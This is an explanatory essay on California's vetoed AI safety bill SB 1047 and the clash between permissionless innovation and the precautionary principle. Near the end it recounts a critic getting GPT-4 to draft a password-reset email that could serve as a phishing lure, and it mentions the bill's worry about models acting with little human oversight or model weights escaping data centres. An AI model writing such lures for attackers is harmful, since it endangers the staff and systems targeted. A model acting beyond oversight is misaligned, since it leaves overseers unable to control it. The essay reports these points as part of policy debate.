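# Permissionless Innovation and the Precautionary Principle in the Debate over California's SB 1047

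## The bill, its opponents and its supporters

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), so the bill would have had effects well beyond the state. AI companies, members of Congress and some of the best-known AI researchers took sides. A group of free-market think tanks opposed the bill on the basis of permissionless innovation, the doctrine that new technologies should be allowed by default and problems dealt with as they appear. They saw the bill as an example of the rival precautionary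 principle, under which serious possible harm can justify restraint before the harm is proved.

### Which models and which harms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers train such a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on additional data, usually on a much smaller scale, for instance to make it better at legal drafting. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so SB 1047 used the amount of computing that goes into a model as a stand-in.

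The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, calculated at average cloud prices when training began. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. The bill also defined a computing cluster as a set of linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that capacity would need between eleven and twelve days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, and longer in practice, because clusters do not run at their theoretical maximum.

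Both conditions had to hold, and the two thresholds are equivalent when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. If computing became cheaper than that, a developer could exceed 10^26 operations for less than $100 million and stay outside the bill, so the dollar threshold would determine which models were covered. From 2027 a state agency could revise the computing threshold, but the $100 million threshold would change only with inflation or through a new law.

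In 2024 the bill may well have covered no existing models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described its target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist" in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an analysis for a hearing that June. Kohler (2024) notes in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that the drafters adapted the computing threshold from President Biden's executive order on AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed the March version in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*. That version, which predated the dollar test, covered a model if it passed 10^26 operations or could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as one that did.

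Under the bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Unmodified copies and copies with various lesser changes were "covered model derivatives", and some of the original developer's duties extended to them. Oddly, the final wording counted a copy fine-tuned with fewer operations as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, a minimum that the June version lacked. Read literally, this definition excluded a hobbyist's cheap fine-tune.

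The bill was concerned with what it called critical harm, meaning any of the following when a covered model or a derivative causes or "materially enables" it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
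- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill put no number on "mass casualties", but it did exclude some harms. It did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other public sources, so a model that repeated a chemistry textbook would not have triggered the bill. It also did not count harm from a larger piece of software to which the model had made no material contribution. Discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes, the usual subjects of state AI laws, fell outside the definition unless they led to harm on this scale.

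### What developers would have had to do

Starting before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. A full shutdown meant halting the training and operation of the model and every derivative the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

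The developer would also have to write and follow a safety and security protocol. The protocol would describe the developer's protections, its tests for the risk of critical harm, how those tests would account for later changes to the model, and the conditions for shutting the model down. It would have to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. Senior staff would be responsible for compliance, and the company would review the protocol every year. The public would see a redacted copy, and the state's attorney general could ask for the full one.

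A second set of duties applied before a developer released a model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care (an earlier version of the bill required "reasonable assurance") to put appropriate safeguards in place, and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced back to the model as far as reasonably possible. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

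Other duties continued for as long as the model was in use:

- **Audits.** From 1 January 2026 an independent auditor would check compliance each year, and the developer would publish a redacted version of the report.
- **Statements of compliance.** The chief technology officer or someone more senior would sign one each year and send it to the attorney general. The first was due within 30 days after release.
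- **Incident reports.** The developer had 72 hours to tell the attorney general of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting on its own other than at a user's request.
- **Whistleblower protection.** Employees could report violations, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm, to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner without retaliation. The protection extended to contractors and to unpaid advisers who worked on these risks, and companies had to run an anonymous internal channel as well.

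Operators of computing clusters had a separate obligation to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

The attorney general would enforce the bill and could sue for damages, court orders and civil penalties. The bill capped penalties for developers at 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model whose training compute cost $100 million. These penalties applied where a violation had caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the agency's updates to the thresholds. The bill also provided for planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute, if the legislature later funded it.

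### From introduction to veto

The dates and votes below come mainly from Bustamante's *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (2024), and the dates of the amended texts from LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024).

| Date in 2024 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Senator Scott Wiener introduces the bill |
| 21 May | The Senate passes it, 32 to 1 |
| 5 and 20 June | The June amendments |
| 19 and 22 August | The August amendments, which Wiener had settled on 15 August |
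| 28 August | The Assembly passes the amended bill, 48 to 16 |
| 29 August | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30 to 9 |
| 9 September | The bill goes to the governor |
| 29 September | Governor Newsom vetoes it |

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16. The official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), lists the members on each side by name, but two published accounts give different figures. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives 41 to 9, which is the tally without the seven ayes and seven noes added after the roll closed, as members may ask to do. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, issued on the day of the vote, gives 49 to 15. That figure also totals 64 votes but counts one no as an aye, and the journal records no member switching.

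The Senate had to vote a second time because the Assembly had amended the bill and both houses must approve the same text. Newsom then vetoed it, objecting that it applied to models based on their size, regardless of the settings in which people used them.

### Who was for it and who was against

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and its sponsors are the outside groups that propose and campaign for it. SB 1047's author was Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represented San Francisco in the state senate, and it had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic policy and against the concentrated power of large technology companies. Encode Justice was founded by students and organises young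 people around AI policy.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, backed the bill too. Anthropic gave it measured support after some of the changes it proposed were adopted, and Elon Musk was cautiously in favour. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). So did trade associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, both Democrats in Congress from California, criticised the bill, although a Democratic legislature had passed it. Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, warned that it would hold back open-source development and academic work.

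The companies' objections were partly about their own costs and competitive position. The think tanks came to the bill with a position on technology policy that long predated it:

- The R Street Institute, in Washington, favours free markets and limited government.
- The Abundance Institute, a younger nonprofit based in Utah, promotes emerging technologies, AI and energy among them.
- The Mercatus Center is a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University in Virginia.
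- The Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank in Washington.
- The Competitive Enterprise Institute, also in Washington, campaigns against what it regards as excessive regulation.

### Rules before harm and rules after it

Much of the argument between these groups is about timing. Lawyers and economists call a rule ex ante if it applies before any harm has occurred, and ex post if it responds to harm afterwards. The driving test and the duty to keep a car's brakes in repair are ex ante rules, since they bind drivers who have never hurt anyone. The rule that a careless driver must pay for the injuries in a crash is ex post. Ex ante rules do not always require permission. An examiner has to pass the driver, but in many places the duty to maintain the brakes applies without anyone having to approve them before each journey.

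California's civil code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and this general rule could apply to AI developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee listed it as existing law when it took up SB 1047. The bill would have kept this rule, which applies after an injury occurs, and added its own penalties and duties for covered models that apply before any harm occurs.

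The two sides disagree about whether the state should have imposed those duties on the developers of the largest models before any such model had caused a critical harm, or left developers free to build and release them and dealt with harms as they appeared. They also disagree about what the duties required, particularly whether a developer would have had to prove its model safe before releasing it.

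## What permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle say

Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2016) is the fullest statement of the free-market groups' doctrine. The Mercatus Center first published the book in 2014, and Thierer expanded it for this second edition. The rival doctrine, the precautionary principle, has no single text. It developed in environmental law, and its best-known versions differ widely in what they require of people who want to try something new.

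### Freedom as the default

Thierer begins with what he calls the permission question, which is whether the creators of a new technology should have to get approval from public officials before they develop and release it. He answers that they generally should not, and that the law should allow experiments with new technologies and business models unless someone makes "a compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm to society.

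This is a rule about the burden of proof, so it must specify who has to prove something and how convincingly. Thierer clearly places the burden on anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance. They must explain why experiments with it should stop and support the explanation with a benefit-cost analysis. He is less consistent about how much they must show. In the preface, a compelling case is enough, which a good forecast might provide. In the first chapter, he wants "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothesized, harm" before policymakers restrict the use of a technology. Under a strict reading, nobody could meet that standard for a technology that nobody has used yet.

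Thierer leaves government a role. He calls the doctrine an aspirational goal, and he objects to precaution that the state imposes on everyone, but not to families and companies choosing to be careful. He relies largely on existing law to address harm when it occurs. Victims can sue over defective products or invasions of privacy, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive practices. He also relies heavily on education, social pressure and the press.

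People who prefer remedies after harm to rules before it may still want those remedies limited, however. Thierer thinks today's internet would probably not exist without Section 230, a 1996 provision that removed one such remedy by shielding online services from liability for what their users post. His policy is therefore lighter than one that simply replaces rules before harm with liability after it.

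Thierer's main argument is that regulators routinely overlook the benefits people forgo because of rules, which economists call opportunity costs. Until the early 1990s, rules barred commercial use of the internet, and a 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending email for profit over the ARPAnet, the internet's predecessor, was antisocial and illegal. The people who made these rules probably meant well, but they could not have known what the rules were preventing, because the online shops, search engines and social networks that followed did not exist yet.

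Thierer also argues from history that people adapt to new technologies. Critics greeted the telegraph, the portable camera, caller ID and Gmail with alarm, but people soon adjusted to each. Privacy advocates attacked Gmail in 2004 because it matched advertisements to the words in users' messages, yet by the summer of 2012 it had 425 million active users. These examples are good evidence that early fears are often exaggerated. They are weaker evidence about a technology that could do enormous damage the first time it went wrong, because Thierer picked technologies whose harms left people time to adjust.

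### Trial and error, and the internet policy of 1997

Thierer takes much of his theory from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whose *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts two strategies for dealing with danger, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means trying to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage. The essay *Carrying the Fire* quotes Wildavsky's description of it as "a mode of control by a central mind". Resilience is the ability to recover from harm and learn from it, so that people are better prepared afterward.

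Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy. He argued that if people may try something only when they already know how it will turn out, they can try nothing, because they find out by trying. A milder rule that only makes trials more expensive still leads people to try fewer new methods, so existing hazards that those methods might have reduced go on hurting people. A safety rule can therefore make people less safe, even though nobody can identify the particular people it hurt. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Reason's review of the book, describes the alternative as a very large number of small forays into the unknown. Some of the people who make them are harmed, and everyone else learns where the hazards are.

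The forays must be small because society can learn from a failed one only if the failure leaves most people unharmed and able to respond. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years earlier, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978), an essay on the American presidency, had described hypothetical conditions so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. Wildavsky and Weiner wrote that people in that situation would need to "anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". So the preference for resilience had a limit from the beginning, which depends on how far an error can spread.

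Thierer's model in actual policy is the Clinton administration's *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. President Clinton announced its 1 July 1997 release in the White House's *Text of the President's Message to Internet Users* (1997). The White House wanted the private sector to lead and governments to avoid undue restrictions on online trade. Where law was necessary, it was to be "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple". Officials saw licensing requirements as a possible danger to the new market and expected technology-specific rules to be outdated by the time they took effect. Clinton also directed the heads of federal agencies to follow these principles, according to the White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997).

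Even this framework left room for later intervention. The White House thought rigid rules for electronic payments were premature and preferred to monitor experiments case by case, but it said government might eventually have to act to keep payment systems safe and sound. Most of the framework dealt with taxes, tariffs, contracts and copyright, where mistakes can be expensive but a legislature can usually correct them. Thierer wants to extend the same approach from "bits" to "atoms", including drones, driverless cars and medical devices. His claim is much broader than the administration's, and the success of online commerce supports only part of it.

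### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle also began as government policy. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and the principle's best-known critic, traces it in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) to West German environmental policy in the mid-1970s, and from there to a 1982 United Nations charter, the treaty of the European Union and more than a dozen other international documents. He distinguishes weak versions of the principle from strong ones.

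The standard weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage". It does not cover trivial or easily repaired harms, or measures that cost more than they need to. Scientific uncertainty is the only excuse it rules out, so a government can still decline to act because a measure is too expensive or a threat is minor. It also does not require anyone to prove that an activity is safe.

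The best-known strong version came out of a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, in January 1998. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) contains the participants' statement. They agreed that when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, people should take precautionary measures even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. They also stated that the proponent of an activity, not the public, "should bear the burden of proof", a requirement absent from Principle 15.

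The participants supported the reversal because they thought existing methods of risk assessment gave new products the benefit of the doubt. When a product later turned out to be harmful, its victims had to prove what had hurt them, which was difficult. The maker of a chemical knows far more about it than the people who drink it in their water, so it can seem fair to require the maker to produce the evidence.

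Even so, the statement leaves a lot open. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the participants set no limit on the cost of the measures. They also did not say how much proof would satisfy the burden or what should happen in the meantime. A precautionary measure could be a ban, a warning label or a monitoring programme. They did ask for an open and democratic process to examine all the alternatives, "including no action".

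Thierer's definition of the precautionary principle is closest to the strong version and in some respects goes beyond it. He describes it as the belief that society should curtail or disallow innovations "until their developers can prove that they will not cause any harm". He includes harm to cultural norms and traditions, which neither the Rio nor the Wingspread text mentions. His notes quote Sunstein's remark that the principle takes many forms, but he argues against the version he defines. A law can be precautionary in the Rio sense but not in Thierer's, so critics who use the same word for both can make a modest safety duty sound like a ban.

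### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein thinks the weak version is sensible and nearly empty, since everyone already takes precautions against uncertain dangers by wearing seat belts and buying smoke alarms. He objects to the strong version, which he reads as requiring regulation whenever an activity carries a plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. Sunstein (2002) argued in *The Paralyzing Principle* that this version "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he called the principle literally incoherent because "it forbids the very steps that it requires" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Freeman Essay 141*, 2018).

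This is because regulation carries risks too. A rule can deprive people of something that would have protected them. Long drug testing, for example, spares patients some bad drugs, but other patients die waiting for good ones. A rule can also push people towards a different danger, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal instead. And an expensive rule makes people poorer, which tends to make them less healthy.

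Sunstein illustrates the last of these with a dispute over arsenic in American drinking water. A proposal to cut the permitted level from 50 parts per billion to 10 would have cost more than $200 million a year. In the worst case the old standard was killing over 100 people a year, but the new one might have saved as few as six. Researchers who link regulatory costs to deaths have estimated that one additional person dies for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million spent. At those rates, $200 million would lead to about 29, 13 or 4 deaths. Sunstein endorses none of these estimates and notes that the link is in dispute. His argument only requires the risk to be plausible, because a principle that forbids every plausible risk of death would forbid both the old standard and the new one.

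He attributes the principle's popularity to how people think about danger. They feel losses more strongly than equal gains and react to frightening outcomes without considering how likely they are. They also tend to assume that nature is benign and that new technologies are the main source of danger. As a result, they see the risks of an activity but miss the risks of stopping it, which makes the principle seem to give clear advice.

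Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version can give practical guidance, and uses the main American law on toxic chemicals to show how it could strengthen a system that protects people too little. This reply has some merit. Sunstein's objection is very effective against a general command to avoid risk, but the Wingspread statement also contains a rule about who must produce evidence, and people can follow such a rule. Drug regulators, for example, keep a medicine off the market until its maker has tested it. This does not paralyse them, although some patients may die because of the delay. Sunstein's argument still shows that such a rule has victims as well as beneficiaries, and that someone has to compare them.

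The objection doesn't support leaving everything alone either. Strong precaution also forbids inaction, and Sunstein himself cites a collection of cases, including asbestos, in which governments responded too slowly to real dangers. Those cases belong alongside Thierer's list of false alarms.

### Two exceptions for catastrophe

Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* supplements cost-benefit analysis with a narrow Anti-Catastrophe Principle. It applies to catastrophic risks "to which probabilities cannot be assigned", as Sunstein (2005) puts it in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of the same book. Economists call this uncertainty. They use "risk" for cases where the odds are known, such as roulette. Under uncertainty nobody can calculate an average outcome, so Sunstein thinks regulators might do best to follow a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst case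 is least bad. His main example is climate change.

Sunstein attached the conditions that regulators choose the least costly way of achieving their aim and not avert one catastrophe by steps that risk another. A later article, *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006), gave two further reasons for special care. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from an improbable disaster can be, and politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. For irreversible harms, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) suggested that regulators who lack information should pay for an "option", spending something now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later.

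Thierer makes an exception for catastrophe too. He added it in the 2016 edition because readers of the first edition kept asking when precaution makes sense. Permissionless innovation should remain the norm, he writes, but a threat of "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic harm" could require "at least a light version" of the precautionary principle. He gives uranium and bazookas as obvious examples of things governments rightly restrict. He also sees a case for prudence with human cloning and some genetic experiments, because they raise questions about what it means to be human.

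The exact scope of the exception is unclear. An accompanying table lists features of harms for which precaution might make sense, but the sentence in the text omits the first, "highly probable". That sentence seems to require all four of its features, yet a few pages later Thierer refers to "immediate, irreversible, or catastrophic outcomes", as if one might be enough. Even when a harm qualifies, he wants policymakers to first weigh benefits against costs and consider alternatives to regulation.

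Thierer takes the term "anti-catastrophe principle" from Sunstein, whom he cites, but the version in his table differs considerably from Sunstein's. Sunstein's principle is for cases where nobody can say how probable the disaster is. The table requires that harm be highly probable, which nobody could establish in those cases, so it would exclude them. It also requires that harm be immediate, which would exclude most of the damage from climate change. The sentence in the text, which requires only a threat, is much closer to Sunstein.

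| Text | Harm that triggers it | Likelihood required | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement | Any threat to health or the environment | Some causes and effects may be unproven | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
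| Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle | Catastrophe | Unknown | Regulators may act to eliminate the worst case |
| Thierer's exception | Tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic harm | A threat in the text, "highly probable" in the table | At least light precaution, after a benefit-cost analysis |

Permissionless innovation is a default with an exception, and weak precaution can fit within that exception. Someone could hold that people may try new things without asking permission, and also that where the possible damage is serious or irreversible, a government need not wait for certainty before it takes cost-effective measures. Principle 15 does not contradict the first half of that view. There would still be some disagreement over how to judge measures. A measure is cost-effective if it is the cheapest way to reach a goal, whereas a benefit-cost analysis also assesses whether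 the goal is worth the cost. But people who disagree about which test to use can usually discuss a particular measure. Thierer and the Wingspread participants disagree much more, because they start from opposite presumptions about who has the burden of proof.

### An app and a pathogen

Suppose a small company wants to release a phone app that records where its users run and how fast. Most of the app's possible harms fall in the column of Thierer's table where precaution generally makes no sense. They are improbable or minor, and the company can correct most faults with an update. If the company misleads its users, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue it. Principle 15 would not apply, because the app threatens no serious or irreversible damage to the environment.

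The Wingspread statement could apply, because it covers any threat to health. A critic might argue that the app encourages people to run until they injure themselves, and the company would then have to rebut this. Evidence to settle the matter would be hard to get before anyone had used the app, and people who might have taken up running would go without it in the meantime. Permissionless innovation gives a better answer, though not a perfect one. If the company leaks a user's location history to a violent former partner, no update can undo the leak. A narrow duty to protect location data might be worth imposing from the start, even though the app as a whole needs no approval.

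Suppose a laboratory wants to alter a virus to find out whether it could spread more easily between people. The possible harm is tangible, catastrophic and irreversible, since nobody can recall a virus that has begun to circulate. It is arguably immediate as well, because an accident could happen as soon as the work began. But it is not highly probable, if we assume that most such experiments would end without an accident.

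If every feature in Thierer's table is necessary, the experiment doesn't qualify for precaution, and the law should leave the laboratory alone until something goes wrong. That would be strange, and his own examples count against it. Most people who owned uranium or a bazooka would never cause a disaster with it, yet he thinks governments are right to restrict both. He seems to accept in these cases that a sufficiently bad outcome can justify a restriction even when it is unlikely. An unlikely outcome can also carry a large expected loss. If, hypothetically, an experiment had one chance in 10,000 of starting an outbreak that killed a million people, the expected loss would be 100 lives, which few people would call negligible. In practice, the laboratory might have no reliable way to estimate the odds, in which case Sunstein's principle would apply.

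Sunstein's warning about risks on both sides still applies. The experiment might help scientists prepare a vaccine against a virus that would evolve even without the experiment, so a ban could also contribute to a catastrophe. Maximin does not clearly favor either choice when the worst case is a pandemic both ways, and regulators would have to ask how the experiment changes the likelihood of each pandemic.

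They would not have to settle that question before requiring sealed rooms, trained staff and a written plan for accidents. These precautions cost little compared with an outbreak, and they leave the laboratory free to do its research. Weak precaution supports them if Principle 15 is extended from the environment to public health, and Thierer's exception supports them if a threat is enough to trigger it. The Wingspread participants would also require the laboratory to show that the experiment was safe, but their statement does not set a standard for showing this.

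## The free-market case that the bill reversed the burden of proof

Thierer and other free-market critics thought SB 1047 would write the precautionary principle into California law. In their view, the bill would make developers show that their models were safe before going ahead, when the state should have to show that the models were dangerous.

Most of them were writing about earlier versions of the bill than the one Newsom vetoed. Under the version Wiener introduced in February 2024, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination", a formal finding, before training began, that the model would not have certain dangerous capabilities. Later versions called a similar provision the limited duty exemption. Developers would have certified their findings under penalty of perjury to a Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department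 of Technology that could issue guidance and charge fees. The final bill contained neither the exemption nor the division.

### The argument

The critics made their case in letters, op-eds and newsletters, and few of these set out every step. In its strongest form the argument has six premises:

1. People should be free to develop and release a new technology unless someone shows that it will cause serious harm.
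2. SB 1047 replaced that freedom with a duty on developers to show that a model was safe before they trained or released it.
3. Nobody can show that a general-purpose tool will never help anyone do harm.
4. The harms that worried the bill's supporters were speculative.
5. Existing law can deal with the harms that are real.
6. The bill would have cost people large benefits.

The critics concluded that the legislature should drop the bill or change it substantially.

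The first two premises are not enough for that conclusion. Even Thierer's doctrine has an exception for catastrophe, so someone could agree that freedom is the right default and that SB 1047 departed from it, but still think that weapons capable of mass casualties justified the departure. The critics also needed to claim that the harms were speculative, so that the exception would not cover the bill. They needed the claim about existing law to answer the worry that nobody would be responsible if a model helped someone cause a disaster.

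The third premise makes the alleged duty much more serious. A duty that developers could meet at some expense would slow them down, but an impossible one would force them to give up the model or go ahead and risk punishment.

### Permission from the state

Ten people made the charge directly in a joint letter to Wiener and the legislature. ALEC Action (2024), the advocacy arm of a network of conservative state legislators, dates the letter to 14 June. Neil Chilson and Taylor Barkley signed it for the Abundance Institute, Thierer for R Street, and Jessica Melugin for the Competitive Enterprise Institute. The International Center for Law and Economics also took part, and the copy on its website has no signature from Cato or Mercatus.

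The signatories first objected to "the application of the precautionary principle, codified as a 'limited duty exemption'". They wrote that it would require developers to guarantee, before training started, that nobody could misuse their models for various harmful purposes. They thought this unreasonable for a technology with so many uses, and warned that developers could face civil and criminal liability for "actions beyond their control".

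Dean Ball, a policy analyst who became one of the bill's most persistent critics, explained the reasoning for calling the exemption a burden in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, an essay published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional the week the bill was introduced. To make a positive safety determination, a developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, while leaving a margin for safety and allowing for later modifications. A capability was hazardous if it could enable harms like those in the final bill and those harms would be significantly harder to cause without the model.

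A developer that could not make this determination could still train its model, but it first had to secure the model against sophisticated attackers, be able to shut it down, and follow all the relevant guidance from the state, the federal standards agency, standards bodies and recognised experts. Ball doubted that these sources would always agree. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not start training. Further conditions applied after training, and Ball thought they would make the model difficult to sell. In his view, models without the determination would exist "under the thumb of the State of California". The developer therefore had to show safety or accept close supervision, which Ball regarded as the precautionary principle applied before anyone had built anything.

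In its op-ed *New California AI bill threatens to cripple U.S. innovation*, the R Street Institute described something closer to a licence. It objected to a system "requiring permission from the state at every turn", which treated new models "as dangerous until certified otherwise". According to R Street, the Frontier Model Division would define its own scope, charge fees to companies that sought its approval, and control a "kill switch" that it could use at its sole discretion to shut down a model and everything derived from it.

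R Street and Ball differed on whom a developer would have to convince. R Street pictured officials who could refuse permission. Ball acknowledged that a developer could certify its own model, "with a lot of rigamarole", and saw the penalty for perjury as the threat. He noted that he was not a lawyer, but thought that whoever signed the certificate would be guilty of a felony if it proved wrong, even if they had no part in the harm. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *The California Approach* gives perhaps the strictest reading of the standard, under which a developer must give an assurance of "zero possibility" that a covered model would have hazardous capabilities.

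R Street Institute's *Applying the Precautionary Principle to AI Will Kill Tech Progress* reproduces part of an article about Thierer's views, in which he recommends treating new algorithms as "innocent until proven guilty" and relying on actual evidence of harm. The article's writer objects that the new agency would presume AI technologies guilty until proven innocent. The courtroom comparison restates the rule in Thierer's book that whoever wants to restrict a technology bears the burden of proof.

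Ball used the history of software to argue for the same default. On a July 2024 podcast, *David Rubenstein, Dean Ball, and Alan Rozenshtein on AI Federalism* (Ball, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), he pointed out that Apple spends vast sums on its operating systems and does not submit them to the government for approval. He said that regulating AI models as governments regulate airplanes would be "a radical step" for software, though it might sound like ordinary practice. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he attributed the rise of modern software to "more-or-less permissionless innovation" and the success of open-source software partly to the broad liability waivers that protect its developers. He called the bill "a light attack" on these foundations and wondered whether regulators would stop there.

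### Why developers could not give a guarantee

Ball tested the third premise on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Writing in broken English, he posed as the IT director of a wastewater treatment plant who needed all employees to reset their passwords, and GPT-4 produced a suitable email. A real IT director might make this request, but a hacker could too. By adding a malicious link and forging the sender's address, the hacker could turn the email into a phishing attack, which tricks people into giving away their passwords.

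The model cannot distinguish the two from the request alone. Whether the email leads to a disaster also depends on how well the plant protects its systems, which the model's developer knows nothing about. Ball asked how a company could reasonably exclude the possibility of such an attack on every piece of critical infrastructure. He also wondered what it would mean to have "used" a model to cause harm if the model wrote the email and the hacker did the rest.

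Dean Ball compared AI with computers, since nobody can commit a cybercrime without a computer. Apple could not guarantee that a MacBook would never cause substantial harm, he wrote, particularly one it had not yet built. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, a letter that the economics blog Marginal Revolution published in April 2024, he imagined Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak having to guarantee in the 1970s, with jail as a possible penalty, that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes. He asked whether they would have signed, or even bothered to start the company.

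Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, used a real attack to make a similar point in the foundation's *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes too Far* (2024). In 2000 a 15-year-old known as MafiaBoy took down Yahoo, eBay, Amazon and other sites by flooding them with traffic. He used a personal computer, but Hammond thought it would have been ludicrous to prosecute Microsoft. Estimates of the damage run from $7.5 million to $1.2 billion, depending on whether they include lost business. Hammond concluded from this range that the bill's $500 million threshold was easier to reach than it looked, and that a court would have trouble deciding whether an attack had crossed it.

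Hammond also argued that a developer often can't remove a harmful use without removing a good one. A model that describes a blind person's surroundings could use the same abilities to identify a target for a killer drone. If the danger depends on who uses the model and where, a developer will not find it by examining the model.

The early versions of the bill made this harder by calling for the finding before training. Ball accepted that developers can roughly predict a model's scores on standard tests, but he did not think they could predict each specific ability, because models often acquire unexpected abilities during training. Hammond agreed, and thought the state should not require certification until a model was ready to deploy. Kenneth Stanley, an AI researcher, had the same worry, according to Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, a collection of criticism of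 the bill. He feared that researchers would feel unsafe trying out ideas, and suggested restricting the use of models for unvalidated purposes.

All of this applied more strongly to open-source models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A company that offers a model only through its own website can watch for misuse and cut off users. Once it publishes the weights, it can do neither, and other people can remove its safeguards. Hammond read the shutdown requirement in the version he analysed as covering every copy and derivative, and a developer could meet that requirement only by keeping the model closed.

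R Street gave the example of someone who trains a harmless open model to spread malware. The institute said that the original developers could be fined up to 30 percent of the model's development cost. Smaller companies might prefer to pay for access to closed models from the largest firms, so a safety law could create monopolies. The coalition's signatories accepted that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". They added that safety researchers, including those who study how models work internally, depend on open models. *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that it was unfair to make developers anticipate harms they "neither intended nor caused".

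### Speculative dangers and existing laws

The best-known phrase on the fourth premise comes from Ball's letter to Marginal Revolution, where he called the bill's references to models that break the law on their own and weights that "escape" from data centres "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". He thought the drafters had written the bill for a small group of people who believe that the spread of AI could threaten human existence. In his earlier essay, he wrote that safety advocates would say AI made the listed harms far easier to cause, but that they had said the same about GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4.

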